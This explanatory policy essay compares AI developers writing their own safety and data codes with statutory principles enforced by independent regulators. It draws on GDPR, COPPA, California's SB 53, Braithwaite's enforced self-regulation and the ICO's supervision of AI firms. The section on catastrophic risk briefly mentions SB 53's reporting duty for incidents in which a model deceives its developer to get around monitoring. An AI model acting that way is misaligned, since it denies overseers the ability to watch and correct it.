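# Self-written codes or statutory principles: how to govern AI developers' data and safety practices

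## What separates a self-written code from an enforced statutory principle

Governments have two broad ways to make organisations handle personal data properly or build artificial intelligence (AI) safely. They can write a general duty into legislation, apply it to everyone, and give a public body the power to enforce it. Or they can let each organisation or industry write its own rules, and intervene only in limited ways. Privacy law has tried both approaches, and many mixtures of them, since the 1990s. Legislators now face the same choice over the companies that train the most capable AI models, several of which published their own rules for managing severe risks before any law required them to.

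The question is which design makes organisations comply consistently. "Comply" has two meanings, and an organisation can comply in one sense but not the other. "Design" covers four decisions that legislators can make separately.

### One duty, two codes

A company runs a chatbot and stores the conversations, in which people discuss their health, debts and marriages. How much may the company keep, and for how long?

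The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for the purposes an organisation has in using it. This is a *statutory principle*, a general duty in legislation that binds every organisation in its scope. It does not specify how many days data may be kept or list which data is permitted. A *code*, which is a written set of more specific rules for one organisation or sector, can supply such detail.

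Suppose the company considers two drafts of a code. Under the thirty-day code, it deletes every conversation a month after the user closes it. Under the keep-everything code, it keeps every conversation indefinitely, because any conversation that might help to train a later model counts as "necessary". Both drafts use the statute's word, but the keep-everything code looks like a *departure*, meaning a point on which a code requires less than the statutory principle, or something different from it. The company could reply that it needs the data for training, which is one of its purposes. Somebody has to judge that reply, and the outcome depends heavily on who does.

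A company bound by a statutory principle must still interpret it. The European Commission's business guidance *How much data can be collected?* leaves each organisation to assess how much data it needs. In the Commission's example, a car-sharing firm may require a customer's name, address and credit card number. The company's interpretation is provisional, however, because the company must be able to demonstrate that it complies, and a regulator or a court may find that it has misread the duty. Under a code that lets the company define "necessary" for itself, the company's own definition is final.

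A code need not loosen the statutory principle it applies. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Part IIIAA Privacy codes*, part of a review of Australian privacy law, imagined a code for estate agents with an exhaustive list of the information "necessary" for a tenancy application. The Commission regarded the list and the principle as equivalent obligations, with the list giving agents more guidance. That is right if the list is good, but an agent writing it could include five years of bank statements and still call them "necessary".

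### Approval, equivalence and independence

*Self-regulation* means that organisations write, and largely police, the rules that apply to them. In *co-regulation*, they write the rules under a statute, and a public body approves or enforces them. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on the EU's approach to general-purpose AI, European policymakers at first distrusted codes as a substitute for law but later attached them to it. The think tank interface (2025) makes the same distinction between the EU's code for AI developers, which is backed by enforceable legislation, and international pledges such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

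A statute that lets organisations write codes can limit how far they depart from it through an *equivalence test*, a legal condition that a code must protect people at least as well as the statute. A strict, point-by-point test compares each rule in the code with the matching rule in the statute, so the keep-everything code fails on collection, however good its other parts are. A looser, overall test weighs the code as a whole. Australia's former law used the overall test. The Australian Law Reform Commission reports that a code could replace the statutory principles if its obligations were "overall" at least equivalent to theirs. On that wording, a company could hope to offset a weak rule on collection with a strong one on security. The law has since changed, and the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, now describes codes as additions to the Privacy Act that cannot lessen anyone's rights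 under it.

Some statutes also provide a *safe harbour*, a rule that treats an organisation as obeying the law if it follows an approved code. American children's privacy rules, made under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), contain a plain example. Under the eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, the online federal text of the rule, a company that follows approved industry guidelines "will be deemed to be in compliance" with the main requirements. The EU's AI Act gives its code less weight. Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and those who do not sign must, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 53*, show "alternative adequate means". (The lower-case term has nothing to do with "Safe Harbor", the name of a data agreement between the EU and the United States from 2000.)

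An *independent regulator* is a public body with its own powers, budget and security of office, which the organisations it oversees do not control. The GDPR sets out the requirements in unusual detail. Its *CHAPTER VI*, reproduced by Luxembourg's data protection authority (the CNPD), forbids regulators to seek or take instructions from anybody. Member states must give each authority its own staff and a separate public budget, and members can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The authority can demand information, enter premises, order changes, ban a use of data and impose fines.

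Independence from industry is different from independence from government. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that independent national authorities enforce the GDPR, while the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. No AI developer controls the Commission, but it is the EU's executive, and *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) presents an AI policy that aims to boost industrial capacity as well as ensure safety. Either kind of regulator can suffer *regulatory capture*, in which rules or their enforcement are steered towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's.

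### Four decisions that usually arrive together

People who argue for or against self-written codes tend to consider four variables together: who writes the rule, whether it may depart from the statute, who checks conduct, and what follows a breach. In pure self-regulation, the organisation writes the rule, may depart from any statutory standard, checks its own conduct, and suffers embarrassment at worst when it fails. At the other extreme, a legislature writes the rule, nobody may depart from it, an independent regulator checks conduct, and a breach leads to a fine.

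The features that separate a self-written code from an enforced statutory principle can vary independently. New Zealand's *Privacy Act 2020* permits codes with "less stringent standards" than the statutory principles, but the Privacy Commissioner, a public official, issues them. By contrast, California's SB 53, which the AGORA database of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to write its own *safety framework*. This document describes how the developer will test for and limit severe risks from its models. The developer chooses the content, within a list of topics, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

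The table compares eight regimes on the four variables. It includes the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the White House in 2023, which were not backed by statute. The maximum fine for the EU AI Act comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Regime | Who writes the detailed rule | May it depart from the statute? | Who checks conduct | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
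| White House AI commitments | Companies, by agreement with the White House | No statute to depart from | Mainly the companies | No dedicated penalty; criticism, possibly action over deceptive claims |
| COPPA safe harbours | Industry groups or others; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves | No: "substantially the same or greater protections" | The industry programme, at least yearly; the FTC behind it | Discipline by the programme; possible FTC action |
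| Australian codes, 2001–2014 | Organisations or industry bodies; the Privacy Commissioner approves | Yes, if overall at least equivalent | A code adjudicator or the Commissioner | A complaint and a formal determination |
| New Zealand codes | The Privacy Commissioner | Yes, in either direction, except on rights of access and correction | The Commissioner | The law treats it as a breach of the principle |
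| EU–US Safe Harbor | The US government, in agreement with the European Commission; companies write matching policies | Yes: a separate set of principles stands in for EU law | Companies certify themselves; private dispute bodies and the FTC | Removal from the scheme; FTC action over deceptive claims |
| California's SB 53 | Each large developer | The statute lists topics and sets no level of safety | The developer; the state Attorney General can sue | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
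| EU AI Act with its code of practice | The legislature sets duties; independent experts write the optional code | No: the duties apply to signatories and non-signatories | The European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| GDPR | The legislature sets principles; associations may draft codes for approval | No: codes specify how the principles apply | Independent national authorities, with accredited bodies monitoring codes | Orders, bans and fines; exclusion from the code |

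If each of the four variables had only two settings, there would be sixteen possible designs, and most of them have never existed. The settings also tend to occur together, since a government willing to let firms write the rules is often willing to let them check compliance too. This makes the historical record harder to interpret than either side usually admits. When self-written codes fail, the cause may be that firms wrote them, or that nobody checked whether firms followed them. A law with fines can likewise fail because its regulator has no staff, which is weak evidence about the merits of statutory principles.

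### Code compliance and conformity

Three competing chatbot companies might adopt different codes. One adopts the thirty-day code, another promises to delete conversations after two years, and the third adopts the keep-everything code. If each company follows its own code, an auditor who checks them against those codes will report 100% compliance. If a regulator then applies the statutory principle to all three and finds that only the thirty-day limit keeps data no longer than necessary, the compliance rate is one in three, even though the companies' behaviour hasn't changed.

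*Code compliance* means that a company does what its own code says, while *conformity* means that it meets the common statutory principle, whatever its code says. Code compliance guarantees conformity only if the principle permits everything the code permits. A point-by-point equivalence test, properly applied, ensures this. An overall test does not, because a code with good security rules can pass and still allow a company to collect data that the principle forbids it to collect.

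A company can also break its own code and still treat its users better than any of its competitors do. A fourth company, for example, promises to delete conversations within seven days but takes twenty. A law that punishes only breaches of a company's own code would penalise this firm but not the one that keeps everything. SB 53 works somewhat like this, because a developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own framework, and the Act sets no minimum level of safety for that framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise promising less. How far companies follow that advice is an empirical question, and publication gives them a reason to promise more, because customers and critics can compare frameworks.

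Under a safe harbour, the law treats anyone who follows the approved code as having met the statute. Whether users get the same protection then depends on how well the approving body assessed the code and whether it reviews it later.

Compliance with a company's own code is easier to measure than compliance with a statutory principle. An auditor can check server logs to see whether a company deletes data after thirty days, but deciding whether thirty days is necessary takes judgement, and two competent regulators may disagree. Regulators that publish statistics will therefore be tempted to count code compliance. Where no statute sets a common standard, as with the White House commitments, there is no legal standard to measure conformity against, so anyone comparing companies has to choose an outside standard and defend that choice.

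### What consistent compliance requires

*Consistent compliance* is conformity that is similar across organisations, lasts over time, and shows in conduct as well as in documents.

The same principle can properly lead two firms to collect different data, because a car-sharing firm needs a credit card number and a weather app does not. The problem arises when two firms with the same purpose have very different limits. California's legislature identified a related problem in SB 53 when it found that voluntary reporting by AI developers was not uniformly "consistent and sufficient". Common principles can also produce uneven results if some regulators apply them more strictly than others.

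Durability matters because the author of a code can usually rewrite it. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. A company could therefore loosen its limits repeatedly and still always comply with its code. The COPPA rule, by contrast, requires industry programmes to submit proposed changes to the FTC for approval.

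A policy that promises deletion proves little about conduct, such as what data the company still stores. The eCFR text requires COPPA programmes to review each member's practices, policies and public statements at least once a year. Unless someone outside the organisation has this kind of access, the third property has to be taken on trust.

### Data breaches and catastrophes

Data governance and AI safety governance have different aims, but organisations are hard to control in both for the same reasons. The organisation knows far more about its own systems than any outsider, earns money from the activity that creates the risk, and can write a flattering account of its own conduct. The legal instruments also overlap. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* calls the GDPR's codes of conduct the closest precedent for the AI Act's code of practice. Privacy regimes have decades of complaints, audits and court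 cases behind them and AI safety rules do not, so much of the evidence on how codes work in practice has to come from privacy.

The analogy is weaker for measuring results. After a data breach, investigators can often establish how many people's records leaked, what the records contained and which safeguard failed. (Over-collection is harder to see, since it may harm nobody for years.) With enough breaches, researchers can compare how often they happen to firms under different regimes.

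There is no such series for the risks in an AI developer's safety framework. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Suppose five developers each operate for four years without such an incident, for a total of twenty developer-years. If each developer had a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, independently of the others, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of a record this clean. The record can therefore cast doubt on annual risks above roughly 14%, but it is only weak evidence against a risk of 5% or 1%, either of which would be intolerable. The models also change from year to year, so even this weak evidence concerns systems the developers may no longer use.

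Regulators can collect reports of near misses instead. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents short of catastrophe, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Beyond those reports, regulators must judge safety from tests, thresholds and procedures, most of which the developer designed and wrote itself. Regulators are therefore more tempted to accept compliance with a code in place of conformity with the statutory principle for safety than for data, and an error is less likely to be discovered before the harm is.

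## The case for letting organisations write their own codes

The main reason people give for letting AI developers write their own rules is that developers know their own systems, though this knowledge also makes them hard to control. Officials who have never trained a large model will struggle to say which tests would reveal a dangerous one, while the developer's engineers may know. Supporters also argue that a company can revise a code faster than a legislature can amend a statute, that people follow rules they helped to make, that no single text suits both a bank and a weather app, and that companies rather than taxpayers pay for most of the work.

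All five are plausible, and all face objections. Their supporters' attempts to answer those objections have produced several developed designs, each of which leaves a public body some power over the result.

### Knowledge and the motive to use it

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) draws on interviews with more than 200 senior executives to compare company inspectors with government ones. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. Company inspectors could also set traps. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff would dismiss a weak test result as an error and record the drug as full strength, so he slipped understrength samples in among the real ones.

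Self-regulation can reach more firms, too. In 1968 the American securities dealers' own association inspected 45% of its members. The following year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside the association. (These figures count inspections and tell us nothing about how strict they were.)

But a company that knows where its risks lie may still prefer to leave them alone. Braithwaite accepts this. He expects voluntary programmes to stop violations that cost a company money, and to ignore most of those that pay. His answer is *enforced self-regulation*, which keeps the company as author and adds compulsion:

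1. The government orders each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
2. Citizens' groups and other interested parties comment on the draft.
3. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. It may approve only rules that are consistent with minimum standards in legislation.
4. The company sets up its own compliance group to enforce the rules, and government inspectors audit the group's independence and toughness.
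5. If management overrules the group, the director of compliance must tell the agency, and commits a crime by staying silent.
6. The state can prosecute the company for breaking its approved rules.

Parts of this scheme already existed in American coal mining. Mine operators wrote roof-support plans, which a federal agency approved. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for failing to follow such a plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking rules of this kind.

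The courts could hold a company strictly to its own text even when nobody was worse off. The carmaker Chrysler broke specifications in a certificate that the government had issued on the basis of Chrysler's application. It argued that its vehicles still met the federal emissions standards, but it had to pay whether or not they did. In Braithwaite's scheme, the approval stage is supposed to stop companies from responding by promising less, since the agency can reject a draft that promises too little.

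Readers of Braithwaite's early drafts worried most about the compliance group, because its members work for the company they inspect. He would have the group report to the chief executive or a board committee, and let compliance superiors decide its members' pay and promotion. He admits that management could still make their lives miserable in smaller ways. His best safeguard is the director's criminal liability. But a director has little to fear unless somebody outside the company occasionally finds what the group concealed, so the state still needs its own inspectors.

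### One text for unlike organisations

A duty broad enough to bind everybody can be too vague to enforce. Braithwaite's example is the legal requirement that company accounts be "true and fair". Accountants disagree about what that means, so a company on trial can usually find an eminent accountant to defend its books. A single set of detailed rules would be clumsy, because a backyard business and a multinational need different accounts. If each company writes its own accounting rules and an agency approves them, a prosecutor only has to show that the company broke them.

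Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, specify when this kind of flexibility is worthwhile. Where firms are alike and their technology is stable, a regulator can prescribe the equipment or method. Where results are easy to measure, it can set a target and leave the method to the firm. Management-based regulation, which requires firms to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them, is most justified where neither condition holds. The catastrophic risks of AI fit that description quite well, because they change with each model and leave no record to measure.

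American meat and poultry plants have written their own food safety plans since the late 1990s. Each plant lists what could contaminate the food from its arrival onwards and identifies the points where it can control each hazard. It sets a limit at each point (a minimum cooking temperature, say), decides how often to check, and writes down what it will do when something goes wrong. The Department of Agriculture does not approve these plans in advance, though it can later find them inadequate.

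Coglianese and Lazer illustrate the problem of motive with a numerical example. Suppose a firm thinks that planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save it $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can make firms carry out whatever their planning reveals, and there is also a 10% chance of discovering a measure that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. A regulator that enforces plans without requiring firms to make them could end up with less planning than if it had not intervened.

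Their answer is to penalise both the failure to plan and the failure to carry out the plan wherever a firm has no private reason to do these things, which they think is probably the most common case. But even with penalties, a firm gains little by writing down a hazard that no inspector would find, particularly if the remedy is expensive, and its expertise would have been most useful for those hidden hazards.

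The early record of the meat programme suggests the gap was large. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44 of them, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, and lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself.

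*Salmonella* in meat and poultry nevertheless fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that this comparison does not control for other causes. One possible cause is the department's own limits on *Salmonella*, which it introduced alongside the plans and which applied whatever a plant had written. The figures are therefore decent evidence for combining self-written plans with a common standard, but weak evidence for the plans alone. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought the general approach deserved more use but doubted that its results would be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend on it.

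### Keeping up with the technology

If researchers discover that a common industrial chemical causes cancer, an agency writing one rule for everybody must hear objections from every industry that uses it, and firms wait for the final wording before they spend anything. Braithwaite argues that under enforced self-regulation, every company would have to redraft its own rules at once, and the willing ones would start following them while the agency argued with the rest.

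In *Allocating lawmaking powers*, the economists Grajzl and Murrell (2007) model this advantage and its drawback. They represent the effect of a law as a single number. The legislature aims at *L\**, but unforeseen events push the outcome to *L\** + *ε*. Whoever has the power to write supplementary rules can then make a correction of size *ΔL* at a cost of *γ*(*ΔL*)², where *γ* measures how rigid the rule-writing process is. Grajzl and Murrell assume that *γ* is lower for an industry than for a government.

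If we ignore bargaining, a rule-writer in this model who wants to return to *L\** will undo a share 1/(1 + *γ*) of the shock. If *γ* is 1 for the industry and 3 for the government, the industry corrects half of the error and the government only a quarter. But the industry would rather move the outcome towards its own preferred level than back to *L\**, and the power to write the rules strengthens its position when it bargains with the government. Self-regulation therefore looks better as the future becomes harder to predict, which favours it in AI, but its speed comes with a bias towards industry. The model assumes the industry's cost advantage and does not test it.

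A company can also use that speed to loosen its code. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a body that could move fast while the state keeps a veto. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a *self-regulatory organisation* that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Firms must belong to it to trade.

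In Thomas's version, Congress would create a supervising agency and require AI developers above a certain size to join an industry organisation. He suggests the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary body to which most leading developers already belong. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Major rules would go through public comment and agency approval within months. Minor changes, such as a new version of a test, would take effect immediately, though the agency could later suspend them. The SEC has 60 days to reverse such changes at FINRA.

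If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to submit further test results before releasing it. If the developer released the model without submitting them, the organisation could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the organisation did nothing, the agency could go to court.

Thomas's main argument for compulsory membership is about competition. A developer that spends longer on testing loses customers to one that doesn't, so even a conscientious company has a reason to weaken its own code. A rule that binds every developer removes that reason. This is a good argument, but it supports common rules at least as much as it supports industry authorship, because a statute would bind competitors just as well.

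With perhaps a dozen very powerful members, the organisation could be run for their own benefit. Thomas concedes that a small membership concentrates power. He would counter this with independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He points out that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000. He also notes that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would make some of that influence public.

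### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, agree that governments lack the skill to turn words like "fair" and "robust" into technical requirements, but they object to handing the job to industry. (Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.) They argue that engineers could safely write the standards for riverboat boilers because everybody agrees that boilers shouldn't explode, but have no mandate to settle when a hiring algorithm discriminates unfairly, since people disagree about that.

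Under their proposal, *regulatory markets*, a government decides the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private firms apply for licences to act as regulators, and must show that their methods achieve that outcome. Every carmaker must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can switch to another. The government audits the regulators and withdraws the licences of those that fail. Private regulators should therefore compete on price and convenience, and invent better inspection methods, without competing on how much danger they tolerate.

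A company that chooses and pays its own regulator has an incentive to choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent this, so the government must be able to measure outcomes and be willing to close a regulator that many companies depend on. They accept that governments would need new expertise, and enough competing regulators to make the threat of closure believable. Measuring outcomes is feasible for car accidents, but for the risks in a safety framework the government would have to judge whether a private regulator's tests were valid. Thomas argues that it would need to develop and run its own tests to do this, which would duplicate the private regulators' work.

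### Commitment and cost

An Australian drug executive told Braithwaite that if his company fudged its research results, it was the health department's job to find out. Braithwaite thinks companies would find it harder to maintain that attitude towards rules they had written themselves. He cites organisational research in which people accepted decisions more readily and carried them out better when they had helped make them.

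The argument that companies will be more committed to codes they write themselves has two difficulties. The managers who draft a code are often not the people who have to follow it, and those people may not share the managers' commitment. Braithwaite himself also expects commitment to weaken when the agency rejects a company's first draft. The more the agency improves a code, the less the company will feel that the code is its own. Mine safety officials told him that companies were rarely caught breaking special standards they had asked for, and they credited commitment, but easy standards would produce the same record.

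The savings are also less certain than they look. Companies would pay for most inspections, but the agency would have to read a separate set of rules for every company. This was manageable in coal mining, where officials could approve most plans in a couple of working days and about 90% of dust-control plans were agency questionnaires that companies filled in. An innovative plan could take up to thirty days. In meat inspection, where nobody had approved the plans beforehand, the two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review them all. Approval is quick when plans are routine, but a company's special knowledge matters least for those plans.

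### Writing the detail and departing from the principle

These arguments are mostly about who should write the detail. A code that departs from the statutory principle needs further justification, which most of the five premises don't provide.

A company's knowledge of its own systems helps it choose safeguards that will work, but not decide how much risk other people should have to bear. Being able to update a code quickly matters for test methods and retention periods, which go out of date, and much less for a duty to collect only necessary data, which has no technical content to update. The argument that companies follow their own rules more willingly would also justify a rule that requires nothing, since they would follow that one most willingly. Cost counts slightly against self-written codes, because unusual plans are more expensive to check.

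Differences between organisations provide a good argument for unequal standards, which Braithwaite takes from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Suppose the expected penalty for ignoring a pollution rule is $1 million. Complying with a strict rule would cost a new factory $600,000 and an old one $3 million, so the new factory would comply and the old one would ignore the rule. The old factory would comply with a looser rule that cost it $900,000. Holding the new factory to the strict rule and the old one to the looser rule therefore protects the public more than applying either rule to both.

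The argument is valid, but it depends on the penalty. If the state could raise the expected penalty above $3 million, the old factory would obey the strict rule too. Somebody other than the factory must also decide who gets the looser rule, because every owner would claim to have an old factory. The looser rule deliberately gives up consistency, since the old factory's neighbours get dirtier air. That may be sensible when the alternative is no compliance at all, but the argument is a poor reason to let a profitable AI company choose its own standard.

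American mining law allowed a narrower exception, with a strict equivalence test. A mine operator could ask to replace a detailed safety standard with another method if miners would get "no less than the same measure of protection", or if the standard would make that mine more dangerous. The agency granted about 600 such petitions in roughly five years, at around three working days each.

Even on those terms, Braithwaite would not have let mines negotiate the limit on coal dust. He wanted a single national limit and thought that any mine unable to meet it should close. Hadfield and Clark likewise would have governments set the required outcomes, and Thomas gives a public agency the final say over the industry's rules. A chatbot company could use any of these schemes to argue for deleting conversations after sixty days instead of thirty, but it would have to persuade a public body that indefinite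 retention was necessary before it could keep them all forever.

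## The case for statutory principles and an independent regulator

Supporters of statutory principles want a public body to set the standard itself, not just overrule what companies or private regulators propose. California, whose SB 53 lets each AI developer write its own safety framework, may be moving in this direction. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for every AI company, with independent testing from training to release. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for competing private regulators, among the experts who advised on the recommendations.

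### One minimum for everybody

Few people read a company's retention policy, and someone who falls ill in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start may never have been the developer's customer. A statutory principle gives these people the same minimum protection whichever company's practices affect them. It also stops a company from gaining an advantage over competitors by writing itself a weaker code, without requiring companies to join an industry body.

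British MPs reached a similar view. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, AI developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept.

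A common principle also means that the regulator judges complaints against all companies by one standard. If it ruled that one chatbot company had no need to keep every conversation, other chatbot companies would know that they could face the same ruling. A ruling on one company's own code would have much less bearing on the others.

A regulator normally has to consult before changing how it interprets a principle, whereas a company can rewrite its own code without outside consultation. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on generative AI in 2024, it received over 200 responses. It then refined its position in two areas, one of which was the legal basis for training models on data scraped from the web (Almond, 2024, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information*).

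Supporters also object to letting companies choose and pay the body that judges them. Many public regulators, including Britain's financial regulators, are funded by industry too, but through compulsory levies. A company can't withhold a levy because it dislikes a decision, or take the money to a more lenient regulator.

### How a principle gets its meaning

A company can learn little from words like "necessary" and "fair" alone. They acquire meaning through published guidance, a regulator's decisions in particular cases, and appeal rulings by courts and tribunals. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, emphasises "regulatory conversations", the repeated exchanges in which firms and regulators work out what a principle requires in a given situation.

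The ICO's work on generative AI shows how long this can take. It first put questions to developers in April 2023, according to its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). It consulted from January 2024, published its positions that December, and on 8 October 2026 reported on its supervision of ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

Much of that report concerned necessity. British data law lets a company use personal data for its "legitimate interests" only if, among other conditions, the use is necessary for them. According to the law firm TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the ICO found that developers lacked evidence of necessity and had not explained whether they could have collected their training data differently. The ICO now expects developers to consider less intrusive options, such as synthetic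 data, and to produce evidence that their safeguards work. A broad interest such as "improving AI products" is unlikely to satisfy it without further justification, which could make it hard for a chatbot company to defend keeping every conversation in case a later model needs it.

All ten developers have made changes or promised to. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) adds that the programme began with eleven, but the ICO paused its engagement with xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system. This is mixed evidence for statutory principles. One regulator applied one law to ten competitors and published expectations that every other developer can read. But the law had been in force since 2018, the report came three and a half years after the first questions, and some changes have been promised but not yet made.

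A regulator can also give a principle meaning by punishing conduct that nobody foresaw. Black's example is a scheme by five traders at the bank Citigroup in London. They used a program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, relied on two general principles, which required due care and adequate risk management. It fined Citigroup £4 million and took back £9.96 million in profit.

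### The price of vagueness

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes *rules*, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from *standards*, whose content a court or regulator settles afterwards. "Delete conversations after thirty days" is a rule, while "keep data no longer than necessary" is a standard, as are most statutory principles. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to find the right answer in advance, but standards take more work to use because every organisation has to work out what the law requires of it, and an adjudicator may have to work it out again.

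Whether a specific rule or a general principle is cheaper depends largely on how many organisations need the answer. Suppose a regulator would spend £2 million working out a retention limit for chatbots, and each company would pay £50,000 for advice on the general principle but only £5,000 for advice on a specific limit. The rule would save each company £45,000, so it would cover its cost once 45 companies needed it. On these figures, a principle would suit the dozen or so developers of the largest models, and a rule would suit the thousands of businesses that build chatbots on them. This calculation leaves out the harm from wrong guesses, which could be enormous for a dangerous model.

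Vagueness also affects cautious and bold companies differently. Suppose a company gains £10,000 for each day it keeps its conversations, up to ninety days, and nothing more after that. The fine for keeping them too long is £1 million. Nobody knows where the regulator will set the limit, but it is equally likely to fall anywhere between twenty and sixty days.

A company that expects an inspection will keep the data for only twenty days. Each further day would earn it £10,000 but add 2.5 percentage points to its chance of a fine, at an expected cost of £25,000. A company that puts the chance of inspection at one in ten faces an expected cost of only £2,500 a day, so it will keep the data for the full ninety days. If the regulator would have accepted forty days, the first company has deleted useful data twenty days early and the second has kept it fifty days too long.

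If the regulator publishes the forty-day limit, the cautious company moves to forty days, but the bold one stays at ninety because the extra fifty days earn it £500,000 and the expected fine is only £100,000. It will change only if the chance of inspection rises above one in two, or the fine above £5 million. Guidance therefore corrects over-compliance, but a regulator needs inspectors and large fines to deter companies that profit from exceeding the limit.

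Black describes the cautious half of this pattern in finance. Firms unsure what the FSA meant by "treating customers fairly" bought systems from a relatively small group of consultants, and she reports anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" for the latest and most expensive ones. The principle was supposed to let firms choose how to comply, but it may have pushed them towards the same approach. Black also warns that if a regulator punishes every misjudgement, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, which will destroy the flexibility of principles. She argues that principles need a regulator that negotiates first and increases the penalties for firms that still don't comply.

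The FSA's record does little to support principles-based regulation. Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, writes that the approach's reputation took "a severe battering" in the financial crisis, though detailed rules did not do much better. If both principles and rules failed, the quality of supervision probably mattered more than the wording.

### Adding detail above a floor

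A strict version of this design puts only principles in the statute and leaves the regulator and the courts to supply all the detail. A looser version lets companies or industry bodies write codes that add detail, but those codes cannot permit anything the principles forbid. Australia moved to the looser version when it made its privacy codes supplementary to the statute.

The strict version is hard to sustain, because detail accumulates whether or not anyone publishes it. Black gives the example of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. Its rules set no minimum proportion of shares that a company had to offer the public, but the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%. Regular participants knew this, but outsiders would not have learned it from the rules. If a principle will acquire unwritten details anyway, there is a good case for writing them down and letting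 people who know the technology produce the first draft.

The minimum standard set by statute then depends in practice on how much protection a code gives to those who follow it. The FSA would "confirm" industry guidance. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could cite it against enforcement, and the FSA would not punish a firm merely for departing from it. This was not formally a safe harbour, but lenient guidance would still have lowered the minimum standard for as long as the FSA honoured it. To maintain that standard, a regulator must be able to withdraw its confirmation, and complainants must be free to argue that a code misreads the statute.

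### What independence takes

The GDPR's guarantees of independence include most of the protections a statute can give a regulator. They require a transparent procedure for appointing its members, though the government may make the appointments. A government can also influence a regulator without instructing it, because even a request can affect what the regulator does first. In January 2026, two British ministers wrote to the Information Commissioner asking for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", building on growth commitments the regulator had already made. The ICO (2026) replied in May with a plan that included a code of practice on AI.

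Underfunding can restrict a regulator even when no one interferes in its decisions. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that the budget of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to do its statutory work. Its chair told a parliamentary committee that the freeze amounted to a 35% cut. Regulators at the same hearing said they had most of the law they needed to deal with AI-related discrimination, but that a lack of resources left them mostly reacting to problems.

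A regulator must also have the power to act at the stage when the danger arises. The Commission, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom cannot refuse a new AI product or require companies to seek approval before launching it. They can act once somebody uses the product, which may be soon enough for a biased hiring tool but too late for a model that can help to make a weapon.

Finally, a regulator needs staff who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. Britain already employs such people at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

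### A regulator that can demand the model

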